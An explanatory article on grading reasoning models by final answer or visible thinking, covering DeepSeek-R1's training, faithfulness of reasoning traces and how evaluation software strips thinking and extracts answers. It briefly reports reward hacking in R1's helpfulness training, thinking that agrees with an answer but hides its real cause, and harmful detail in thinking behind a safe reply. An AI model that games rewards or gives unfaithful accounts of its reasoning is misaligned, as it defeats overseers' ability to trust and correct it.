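# Whether reasoning models should be graded on their final answers or on their visible thinking

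## What a reasoning model writes and what an evaluation can grade

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long passage of thinking before it answers. Older language models would often write out intermediate steps if the user added "Let's think step by step" to a question, a technique researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models do this without being asked, and their thinking can run to thousands of words. Two early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

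A reasoning model's output has two parts. Researchers call the first part the thinking, the visible chain of thought or the reasoning trace. The final answer is everything after the thinking ends, whether one letter or several pages. Most tests delete the thinking and grade only the final answer, and people disagree about whether that measures the right thing.

### The output and how DeepSeek trained for it

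DeepSeek-R1 separates the two parts with a pair of tags, like the ones in a web page's code. Suppose the prompt asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. An invented output in R1's format:

> (opening think tag)
> From 14:40 to 16:40 is 2 hours. From 16:40 to 17:05 is another 25 minutes. Wait, does the trip cross midnight? No, both times are in the afternoon. So 2 hours 25 minutes.
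> (closing think tag)
> The journey takes **2 hours 25 minutes**.

Call the prompt x, the thinking r and the final answer y. Then

(r, y) = f(x)

where f is the model together with its settings. It is a slightly odd function, since a model picks each next word partly at random, and a second run on the same prompt can give different thinking and a different answer. The order of writing matters too. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, treats the output as two random draws: first r given x, then y given both x and r. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, a study of harmful content in thinking, write out the probability of an answer accordingly, as a sum over every passage of thinking that could have come before it:

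P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, r) · P(r | x)

Many different passages of thinking, good and bad, can therefore lead to the same answer, and a grader who sees only y cannot tell which one came before it. Both factors on the right-hand side also contain x. The model still has the prompt when it writes the answer, so the answer may not depend on the thinking at all.

Tags are one way to separate a model's thinking from its final answer. NVIDIA's guide *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* also covers servers that return the thinking in a separate field. Some developers instead hide the thinking or show a summary of it.

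DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the peer-reviewed account came from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The work started with a precursor, R1-Zero, and with reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs for each question. Each output earned a reward with two equally weighted components:

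reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For the accuracy reward, a fixed rule compared the model's final result with the correct one, or ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward went to outputs that kept the thinking inside the tags. The training program then took each output's reward, subtracted the average for its group of 16 outputs, and divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training made outputs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

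This reward does not depend on what the thinking contains. DeepSeek chose this design because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, and because they had seen models learn to exploit graders that were themselves neural networks. The reward worked well for getting right answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

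The reward still shapes the thinking indirectly. It applies to the whole output, including the thinking, so any thinking that precedes a correct answer becomes more likely along with the answer, even if the reasoning was unsound.

R1-Zero's thinking was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-passage, so DeepSeek intervened more when training R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's thinking in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more of it to match. DeepSeek trained R1 on these examples before starting its reinforcement learning. R1's habit of writing "I" comes from them. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mostly reflects the company's engineering. The company also added a reward equal to the share of words in the thinking that were in the intended language.

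Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek added rewards for general helpfulness and harmlessness late in R1's training. It graded helpfulness on the final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the thinking, but graded harmlessness on both the thinking and the answer, because harmful material can appear in either. These preference-based rewards applied only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Li and colleagues describe reasoning models in general as trained mainly on rewards for the accuracy and safety of their answers. That is close to right for R1, although its training also put a small amount of direct pressure on the content of the thinking.

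### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation consists of prompts, a model's outputs, a grader that judges each output, and a score that combines the judgements. The grader can be a program, another model or a person.

DeepSeek's own test of R1 on the AIME used the contest problems as prompts. For each problem, R1 wrote 64 outputs of at most 32,768 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AIME answers are numbers, so the grader only had to mark each output right or wrong. R1's score, the average of those marks, was 79.8%. Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so they need a more flexible grader. For two benchmarks of such requests, *DeepSeek-R1* used a version of GPT-4 to compare R1's replies with another model's, and gave it only the final answers to keep length from biasing the comparison.

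In the notation above, a grader is a function g. A grader that judges only the answer computes g(x, y), and one that also considers the thinking computes g(x, r, y). Choosing between them is hard in the abstract, because a score is meant to indicate something beyond itself. A score on old contest problems, for example, is meant to indicate mathematical ability, and other scores are meant to indicate harmlessness or honesty.

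How useful a score is depends on what it is meant to measure. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model can answer correctly ("appeal to ignorance") by recalling a definition. That is fine if the score is meant to measure knowledge, but the right answer is weak evidence that the model can reason. Much the same is true of a right answer to a hard problem that appeared in the training data with its solution. Scoring harmlessness raises a similar difficulty. A model may refuse politely after filling its thinking with dangerous instructions, and whether that output counts as harmless depends partly on who can read the thinking.

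The effect of grading also depends on when it happens. Grading a finished model doesn't change how it thinks, but a grade used as a reward during training changes what the model writes. In DeepSeek's trial of its language reward on a smaller model, the thinking drifted into mixed languages without the reward and stayed in one language with it, though coding performance fell slightly. The helpfulness reward caused a more serious problem. When DeepSeek trained on it for too long, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. Researchers call this pattern reward hacking, because the model had found ways to score well that had little to do with being helpful. A grader that is harmless in an evaluation can therefore do damage in training, and a developer can always decide later to train on an existing evaluation.

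### Faithfulness, and why agreement is not enough

The case for grading a model's thinking would be much simpler if the thinking reliably reflected how the model got its answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and it is a matter of degree. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. R1's thinking, with its "I" and its "wait", is very plausible, but that isn't evidence for or against its faithfulness.

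Agreement is a weaker property. The thinking and the answer agree when the answer matches the conclusion at the end of the thinking, as in the train example. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tests for agreement but calls it faithfulness. A second model receives the question, the thinking and the answer, and checks that if the thinking concludes "B", the answer is also "B". It ignores whether B is correct and allows for changes of direction along the way. Failing this test shows that something is wrong with the output, but passing it proves little.

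For example, suppose the train prompt also included the line "My brother says it's 2 hours 35 minutes," and the model gave that answer, where without the line it would have answered correctly. The brother's guess caused the wrong answer. If the thinking reaches 2 hours 35 minutes through a subtraction error and never mentions the brother, it agrees with the answer but omits what caused it.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to make the idea exact. In faithful thinking, they propose, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer should reach the answer by way of the thinking, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. They break this into three conditions:

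- Sufficiency: the thinking leaves little doubt about the answer. Formally, the entropy H(y | r), a measure of the remaining uncertainty, is low.
- Completeness: for someone who has the thinking, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer, or I(x; y | r) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the thinking changes the answer.

Their typical failure is a hint that changes the answer while the thinking stays nearly the same. That breaks completeness, since the hint predicts the answer and the thinking does not. But in the train example with the arithmetic slip, the hint changed the thinking, which then led to the answer, so all three conditions can hold even though the thinking never mentions the brother. By the plain definition, that thinking seems unfaithful because it leaves out part of what produced the answer. Some researchers resist this conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues cite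 an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that many tests require the thinking to be a complete account, when it may have helped produce the answer without mentioning every influence on it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, say that the field has no consensus on what faithful reasoning is.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest illustration of necessity. They trained very small models on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, the way a clock wraps around at 12. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write the intermediate step 18 − 19 and then the solution, 96. A model could get that solution from the step it has just written or directly from the original problem, and the text would be the same either way. But if a researcher changes the 18 to 50, a model that uses its written step gives 31, and one that ignores it still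 gives 96. Models trained on clean examples used the step. When the researchers corrupted enough of the intermediate steps in the training data, the models switched rather abruptly to ignoring them. These are toy models with a single step of reasoning, so the result doesn't show how often R1 ignores its thinking. It does show that a transcript alone can't establish whether a model used its written thinking. To test that, researchers have to alter the thinking or the prompt and run the model again. The test in *Position* alters the prompt, changing the factors that the thinking presented as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

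Thinking is valid if its steps are correct and support the conclusion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the answer is right. If the train output had claimed that 14:40 to 17:40 is 2 hours and then added 25 minutes, its answer would have been right and consistent with its thinking, but the thinking would have been invalid because the first step is false. Validity also differs from faithfulness. Thinking can be invalid but faithful if the model really did rely on the mistake, or valid but unfaithful if the model already had its answer and wrote a proof to go with it.

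### Four views on what to grade

The oldest practice is to grade only the final answer, which is still what most benchmarks expect, according to NVIDIA. Li and colleagues think an evaluation should also check the thinking for harmful content, since it can contain dangerous detail even when the answer is safe. Nwadike and colleagues recommend grading the quality of the reasoning itself. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) tries to do this by having a model mark the thinking from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. Others think people should read the thinking for signs of what a model is trying to do but not score it, because the score could end up being used as a reward and teach models to write thinking that looks good.

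## How the thinking is removed before scoring, and how that changes results

To grade only the final answer, an evaluator needs software that deletes the thinking, which is called stripping, and then applies a rule to find the letter or number to compare with the correct one, which is called answer extraction. Choices about how to do these steps can change a model's score by several points, and by more than eighty in one extreme case described below.

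### Where the stripping happens

Some evaluators have the server that runs the model remove the thinking. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, the *basic parsers* code splits each output at the closing think tag and returns the thinking and the answer in separate fields. The evaluation software then reads only the answer field.

If the thinking and the answer arrive as one block of text, the evaluation software has to remove the thinking before scoring. NVIDIA's toolkit, NeMo Evaluator, does this with a component between the model and the benchmark. In an example from *Reasoning*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, the model works through 2 + 2 inside tags that mark its thinking, then writes "The answer is 4." The benchmark receives only that sentence.

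The lm-evaluation-harness, a toolkit from the research group EleutherAI, works in much the same way. Hundreds of papers have used it, but it gained a setting for removing the thinking only in July 2025, six months after R1's release, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). The user supplies the model's closing tag as `think_end_token`. The release notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, also list `enable_thinking`, a setting for models such as Qwen that can answer with or without thinking.

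The deletion takes only a few lines of code, but those lines differ between tools. An early version of NeMo's component, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_eval.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor* (2025), deletes everything through the last closing tag, without checking for an opening tag. vLLM's basic parser removes the opening tag, if there is one, and splits the text at the first closing tag. Both methods leave the same answer when the output is normal, with one tag of each kind, but they may leave different answers when it is not.

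### When a tag is missing

Some systems put the opening thinking tag at the end of the prompt, so the model's output contains only the closing tag. vLLM's *hy v4 reasoning parser* describes this as the usual case for the model it handles. The missing tag is usually harmless in itself, and code that ignores opening tags still removes the thinking correctly. But if the code needs a matching pair, it finds no thinking to delete, and the grader receives the whole output as if it were the answer.

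*Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, the documentation for another NVIDIA product, lists some parsers that make the opposite assumption and treat an output as thinking from the first token. If the model skips the thinking and answers directly, such a parser can put the answer in the thinking field and leave the answer field empty. vLLM's basic parser does this when it processes a complete reply that contains no tags. When it streams the reply, processing it piece by piece as the model writes, it puts the same text in the answer field. Parsers for particular models can override both behaviours, and an evaluator may not know to check which behaviour applies.

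A missing closing tag is more serious because it often means the model didn't finish thinking. Suppose the model in the train example hits its length limit after "From 14:40 to 16:40 is 2 hours. From 16:40 to". It has worked out part of the problem but given no final answer. The software can either keep this text or discard it.

NeMo keeps unfinished thinking unless the setting `include_if_not_finished` is changed from True, which NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup* lists as the default. The 2025 code had no such setting but did the same, because it left any output without a closing tag unchanged. The extraction rule then searches the unfinished thinking, where it may find a conclusion the model had already reached or just the last number the model wrote (16:40 in this case). If the setting were False, NeMo would remove this text, the benchmark would receive an empty answer, and the output would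 normally count as wrong.

vLLM's parser effectively makes the second choice: without a closing tag, all the text goes into the thinking field and the answer field stays empty. The same output from the same model can therefore earn a point when NeMo does the stripping and lose it when the server does. Throwing the text away is more consistent with grading only the final answer. Keeping it means that the grade for these outputs, and only these, comes from the thinking.

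Unfinished thinking is common enough that developers run into it while testing their tools. When clefourrier (2025), a contributor to Hugging Face's evaluation toolkit lighteval, tried its new stripping option with a very small Qwen3 model on 2025 AIME problems, many outputs were unchanged because they had no closing tag.

Empty answers can also break the software. NVIDIA warns that they cause errors in some benchmarks. In lmms-eval, a toolkit for models that handle images as well as text, a single missing response could crash the processing and lose the whole run, even if 99 of 100 examples had succeeded. In *fix(api/task): handle None generation responses in process_results*, the programmer dankit (2026) supplied a fix that treats a missing response as an empty string. The fix adds no warning, and dankit acknowledged that it could make missing responses less visible. Without a crash to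 signal the problem, an evaluator could mistake them for ordinary wrong answers.

NVIDIA recommends preventing the problem with a generous length limit, which has to cover both the thinking and the answer. Its example configurations allow 32,768 tokens. NeMo also records how many responses started thinking and how many finished it. In NVIDIA's sample file, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained thinking, and all of those finished it.

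### Finding the answer in the remaining text

Even a clean final answer can be hard for a program to read. A model might write "The answer is (C)", put a bold C on its own line, or give the text of option C without the letter.

This difficulty predates reasoning models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) asked four people to identify the intended answer in 1,000 multiple-choice outputs, and compared their choices with those of automatic methods. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Simple text patterns scored 97.9 against the human readers when the prompt demanded a fixed answer format, but 84.3 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Two language models trained to extract answers scored about 90. The readers still agreed with one another at 97.0, so most outputs had a clear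 answer. The eight models in the study were small, and none was a reasoning model.

The most direct evidence on reasoning models comes from Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. They used the lm-evaluation-harness to test five open models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions across many subjects. Three were Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate versions of R1. Jo and colleagues capped each output at 4,096 tokens to save computation, and tried five extraction rules:

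- strict-match accepts only a set phrase such as "The answer is C".
- flexible-extract takes an option letter in parentheses near the end of the text.
- instructed-format changes the prompt to request the answer in a particular field, then reads that field.
- answer-is-correct accepts a wider range of phrases, such as "C is the correct answer".
- last-extract takes the last capital letter from A to D that stands on its own.

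If a rule found nothing, the output counted as wrong. The rules could also search the thinking.

Strict-match ranked the smallest of the three Qwen3 models first, the 32-billion-parameter model second and the 14-billion-parameter model third. Answer-is-correct reversed that order. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% with strict-match and 89.6% with a version of answer-is-correct adapted to numbers.

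A score of 3.3% on grade-school maths is implausible for a capable model, so an error of that size is likely to be caught. Smaller errors are more worrying, because a few in every hundred questions could reorder two closely matched models without making either score look odd. In one MMLU output, the text of the chosen option ended with a unit written as C, and last-extract recorded the unit as option C. Questions that ask which statement is *incorrect* can also cause errors, because a rule that searches for the word "correct" may pick up an option that the model had rejected.

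Using another model as the grader is not necessarily more reliable. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, Qwen3-32B marked 3.1% of its own outputs correct, while R1-Llama-8B marked 93.9% of them correct. Jo and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and found that Qwen3-32B marked answers incorrect even when they were right, while R1-Llama-8B tended to mark wrong answers correct.

### How much unfinished thinking adds to a score

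Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU outputs stopped before the thinking had ended. Jo and colleagues checked what each model's best extraction rule found in these outputs. The last column below is the share of unfinished outputs multiplied by the share of those that the rule marked correct.

| Model | Unfinished outputs | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | No answer found | Points added to the score |
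|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9% | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% | 2.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.7% | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, 6.2% of all outputs were unfinished, and 42.1% of those contained a correct answer that the rule could extract:

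0.062 × 0.421 ≈ 0.026

Qwen3-8B scored 82.1% with its best rule. About 2.6 percentage points of that came from unfinished outputs, which counted because the rules searched the thinking. An evaluator who treated unfinished outputs as wrong would have reported about 79.5%. Qwen3-32B also scored 82.1% with its best rule, but it would have lost only one point under that policy, so the two models would have been about 1.6 points apart instead of tied.

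Some of these points come from luck. Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and the rule for R1-Llama-8B, which takes an option letter, was right in 26.6% of the unfinished outputs. A letter near the point where the text breaks off may belong to an option the model was about to reject. The best rule for R1-Qwen3-8B looks for a phrase that states an answer. It found one in fewer than half of the unfinished outputs, but was right in 57% of those.

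The low token limit matters a great deal. Jo and colleagues attribute most of the unfinished outputs to models repeating themselves, and some of these loops would exceed any limit. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with a limit of 32,768 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and only 0.2% of the outputs hit the limit. The outputs averaged about 4,900 tokens, more than Jo and colleagues allowed. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks differ, but with a normal limit the 2.6 points would probably shrink to a small fraction of a point.

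Hard problems are another matter. On a set of 90 AIME problems, 9.2% of Qwen3-8B's outputs still ran out of room at 32,768 tokens.

A limit on thinking can also change which of two models scores higher. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a model that thinks more briefly. On the harder of its two problem sets, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 56.7% with 4,000 tokens of thinking to 75.7% with up to 80,000. The briefer model solved about 25 more problems than Qwen3.5-9B at limits from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and 25 fewer with the limit lifted. Both results are fair for their particular budgets, but they are of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the budget was.

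### Asking the model for its answer again

Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration as an alternative to extraction rules. The evaluator gives the model the original prompt and the model's own output, adds "Answer:", and runs the model again with thinking turned off. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can then compare the model's probabilities for each option letter, without needing a rule to find the answer in prose.

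Scores rose for all five models. Qwen3-32B gained the most, going from 82.1% with its best rule to 87.1%, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B gained 1.2 points each. The three Qwen3 models also ranked in order of size, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence that the earlier ranking was an artefact of the rules. This evidence is weak because their reasoning assumes the ranking that the test was meant to determine.

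The human check is better evidence. People judged which answer the thinking supported in a sample of 300 outputs, drawn from three of the models, in which the rule and the regenerated answer disagreed. They agreed with the regenerated answer far more often than with the rule's.

This method scores a new answer instead of the one the model gave, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from one stated explicitly in the output. If the thinking was unfinished, there was no final answer to recover. The model also sees the question again, and Qwen3-32B scores 78.4% on MMLU without thinking, so it could often answer from what it already knows.

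New answers to unfinished outputs account for less than half of Qwen3-32B's 5.0-point gain. Only 2.8% of its outputs were unfinished, and the rule had already marked 37.1% of those correct, so answering all the rest correctly would add less than 1.8 points. At least 3.2 points must come from finished outputs, where the rule had probably missed or misread the answer. For Qwen3-8B, new answers to unfinished outputs could account for the whole gain.

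Another experiment suggests that the method mostly extracts answers already present in the output. Jo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B's outputs to other models and had those models write the regenerated answers. With Gemma-3-1B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters, the score was 86.9%, almost the same as Qwen3-32B's own 87.1%. A model that small could not score nearly as high on MMLU by itself, so it must have taken most of the answers from Qwen3-32B's outputs.

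The method is less impressive on GSM8K. People checked the cases where the regenerated answer differed from the extraction rule's answer, and found that the regenerated answer was right in 16.3% of them and the rule's in 6.1%.

Answer Regeneration is a reasonable way to estimate what a model had worked out by the time it stopped, but a poor measure of what a user would have received, because a user whose reply breaks off mid-thought has no second request sent automatically. Evaluators who use it should say so and ideally publish the ordinary score next to it.

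### Thinking that continues after the closing tag

All the stripping software described so far relies on the closing tag to mark the end of the thinking. This is safe when the model writes the tag itself. But to save compute, some systems cut the thinking short by inserting the tag, either when a budget runs out or when the model seems to have settled on an answer.

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested this on four reasoning models and five maths and science benchmarks. They used two methods to decide when to stop the thinking. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at certain points and stops once the model is confident enough in it. DynaSoR prompts for trial answers at regular intervals and stops once they agree. Both methods then insert a closing tag. Sometimes the model kept thinking where the answer should have been, then wrote a second closing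 tag before answering.

The rate varied widely between models. Averaged over the benchmarks, it was 33.9% for QwQ-32B with DEER and 22.8% with DynaSoR. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, it was 16.3% with DEER and 28.4% with DynaSoR. The other two models stayed below 3%. Koh and colleagues found no cases when the models ended their thinking themselves. On one maths benchmark, the R1 imitator's rate rose with the amount of thinking cut, reaching about 40% when DEER removed nearly all of it.

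The text before the second tag looks like ordinary thinking. In the affected AIME outputs from the R1 imitator under DEER, it had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained "Wait" 22 times, while the text after the tag had a median length of 463 tokens and no "Wait".

The two pieces of stripping code give different results when a model writes a closing tag, continues thinking, and then writes another closing tag before its reply. vLLM's parser splits at the first closing tag, so the grader could receive thousands of tokens of thinking as part of the answer. NVIDIA's 2025 code deletes everything up to the last closing tag, leaving only the short reply. A grader that takes the last boxed result, as Koh and colleagues did, would usually get the same result from both. A grader that judges all the text it receives for harmful content or clarity could reach a very different verdict.

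The extra thinking may have produced the answer even if it is deleted before scoring. Koh and colleagues increased the R1 imitator's attention to the inserted tag, which suppressed most of the continued thinking. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 affected outputs from one maths benchmark, and from 84.1% to 68.2% on the 44 from GSM8K. In an evaluation meant to measure how well a model does with a short thinking budget, some correct answers may therefore depend on thinking beyond that budget.

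The same problem can spoil a comparison with thinking turned off. When Koh and colleagues had QwQ-32B skip the thinking phase, it later wrote a closing tag in 60.3% of its outputs, and its answers averaged 4,794 tokens, compared with 636 after normal thinking. Its accuracy was 79.7%, not far below the 83.1% it reached with thinking, but the lower figure can hardly be called a score without thinking.

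### Publishing answer and truncation rates

Some papers from 2026 address these problems by reporting two extra figures. The answer rate is the share of outputs in which the grader found a usable answer, and the truncation rate is the share that hit the length limit. Althoubi recommends reporting the answer rate next to every accuracy score, along with the token limit and the truncation rate for each benchmark. A single truncation rate for all benchmarks would hide which benchmarks the limit affects.

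Althoubi takes the rule about answer rates from Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026). Bahuguna also tried to compare a hosted model with thinking on and off, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it.

Althoubi could make that comparison directly by running two Qwen3 models, since each can answer with thinking on or off. Before checking the answer rates, Althoubi set a maximum difference of two percentage points between modes. All ten comparisons, across two models and five benchmarks, stayed within it. The largest gap in answer rates was 1.9 points, for Qwen3-32B on AIME. In that comparison, 7.9% of outputs hit the limit with thinking on and 4.6% with it off. The extra length of the thinking therefore prevented some answers, but far too few to explain the difference in accuracy, which was 76% with thinking and 23% without.

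*Concise-9B* gives accuracy at each thinking budget, which serves a similar purpose. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which compares two training methods for small models, the limit was only 2,048 tokens and the effect was much larger. On MMLU-Pro, 41.9% of the thinking passages from one method hit the limit, against 35.5% from the other. When a passage hit the limit, the software added an answer marker and read an answer from the incomplete thinking. The paper warns that its comparison therefore mixes answer quality with truncation rate, and presents the result as descriptive only.

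The share of outputs that hit the length limit and the share without a usable answer measure different things, so one can't replace the other. Gemma-3-12B, a model without a thinking mode, almost never hit the limit on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. It still failed to give a usable answer 7% of the time, because it returned a calculated value instead of an option letter. Its accuracy was 35.9% over all outputs and 38.6% over those with a usable answer. On AIME, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on scored 72.2% and 78.3% by the same two measures, and its missing answers came mainly from outputs that hit the limit.

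## The case for grading only the final answer

People act on a model's final answer. Someone who asks how long a train journey takes and is told 2 hours 25 minutes will plan around that figure, whatever the model wrote in its thinking. A company that builds a model into its own software may use the final answer and discard the thinking.

Most benchmarks also require only an answer, and some don't grade prose at all. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a test called ExploitBench. The model tries to attack a version of a browser engine with a known security flaw. The score depends on 16 signs of success, from a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. An attack works whether the model planned it well or found it by luck, and anyone worried about attacks mainly needs to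 know that it works.

### Thinking as a draft

Defenders of this view see the thinking as a draft. Writing down a possibility to check it is different from asserting it, and most people would object to being graded on their rough notes.

Suppose a user asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. One model writes in its thinking, "Two tablets every four hours would be 12 tablets, or 6 g. But the daily limit is 4 g, so no more than 8." Its final answer is 8. Another model checks nothing and answers 12. A grader that counts dangerous statements anywhere in the output finds one in each and gives both models the same mark, although only the second model's user is in danger. A model that raised three bad ideas and rejected them all would score worse than either. Grading the thinking this way penalizes self-correction, which is a large part of the reason for thinking before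 answering.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. However, the algebra before the interruption was correct, and the new attempt starts by repeating the same step. A grader could mark the passage down for repetition or up for checking, but a user could not learn from either mark whether the model's final answer was right.

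Rules for judging replies can also work poorly for judging thinking. DeepSeek's online service sends some conversations to a second model for a safety review, with instructions to count unsafe content as a violation even when a disclaimer comes with it. This makes sense for a reply, since a bomb recipe is dangerous even with a warning attached. Applied to thinking, the same rule could leave a model little room to spell out a harmful option and reject it.

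A grader can avoid some of these problems by giving credit for corrections, so the argument that thinking is only a draft counts mainly against crude ways of scoring it. But the grader then has to decide whether the model was proposing, testing or adopting each doubtful sentence, which is harder than reading an answer. The argument is also weaker for dangerous information than for mistakes. A wrong dose that the model later corrects does little harm to someone who reads as far as the correction, but a reader can still use working instructions for a weapon even if the model then decides to leave them out of its answer.

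### Length and fairness

Thinking is usually much longer than the answer. In a sample log entry from NVIDIA, the thinking has 1,905 words and the answer has 85. If a grader received both, 96% of the text would be thinking.

This matters most for open-ended requests, where a grader often compares two replies and picks the better one. Graders, including human ones, can mistake length for quality. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between replies from anonymous models, added a "style control" setting to separate the effects of length, formatting and tone from those of substance.

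This is why DeepSeek kept R1's thinking from the judge on its two open-ended benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores of 87.6% and 92.3% respectively. The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical adjustment to estimate how often R1 would have won if both replies had been equally long. Removing the thinking was still sensible, because such adjustments suit ordinary differences in length, and a text 20 times as long as its rival would be far outside that range.

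Since the scores cover only the answers, they don't show how much including the thinking would have changed them. Including it might have lowered the scores if the judge disliked pages of false starts. Whether the scores rose or fell, they would have been a worse measure of how helpful the replies were.

R1's training gives another reason to measure replies separately. The final stage, which included the reward for helpful answers, raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Replies can evidently improve a great deal with little change in mathematical ability. But some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to the test. DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label the 66,000 pairs of replies behind its helpfulness reward, so the training favoured the kind of reply that scores well on such benchmarks.

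### What developers let people see

An evaluator can grade thinking only if the developer provides it, and not all developers do. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid the original thinking and showed users a summary written by a model. Competition was one of its stated reasons. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the thinking for signs of trouble, which meant not training the thinking to follow company policy. It did not want to show users such unfiltered text.

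Anthropic chose to display the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says that people generally trust outputs more when they can see the chain of thought. Anthropic also hoped that users would judge answers better and write better prompts, and that outside researchers would study why thinking helps and whether it is faithful. But anecdotally, seeing a model's reasoning made it easier to work out how to get past the model's safety training, so Anthropic kept the option of changing its approach in later models.

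Anthropic used that option in May 2025. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model summarised the longer passages of thinking. Only about 5% of passages were long enough to trigger this, and users saw the rest in full. Developers who needed the full text could opt in to a special mode. Anthropic had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking except in extreme cases of harmful content.

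Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, so anyone who runs a model such as R1 on their own machines gets every word of its thinking. In 2026, CAISI could still download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, but it had to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. The companies decide what those services return, and their choices in 2024 and 2025 may not match what their models show in late 2026.

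### Why a ranking needs the same kind of text

Suppose an evaluator ranks several models with a grader that reads both the thinking and the answer. For an open-weight model, the grader computes g(x, r, y), as before. If the developer shows only a summary, the grader computes g(x, s(r), y), where s is the summarising model. If the developer hides the thinking completely, the grader can compute only g(x, y). A difference between two models' scores could therefore come from the models or from what their developers chose to disclose.

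When the visible thinking is a summary, a mark for coherence would partly measure how well the summariser writes, because the summariser will probably cut repetition and dead ends. A mark for harmlessness has a similar problem, because the summary may leave out the most harmful sentence. Developers would also have an incentive to hide a model's thinking, since doing so could improve its score without changing the model.

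Claude 4's policy of summarising only the longest passages of thinking would cause trouble even when scoring a single model, because long thinking tends to go with hard questions. Without the special mode, a grader would see the original thinking on easy questions and another model's summaries on many of the hard ones.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, separates how a model generates its output from how an evaluator scores it. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but the scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be the same. A ranking that scored thinking would be hard to hold to that standard unless the evaluator had every model's full thinking. Evaluators can get this for open-weight models, so the comparability argument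 applies to scoring thinking in rankings that mix open-weight and closed models.

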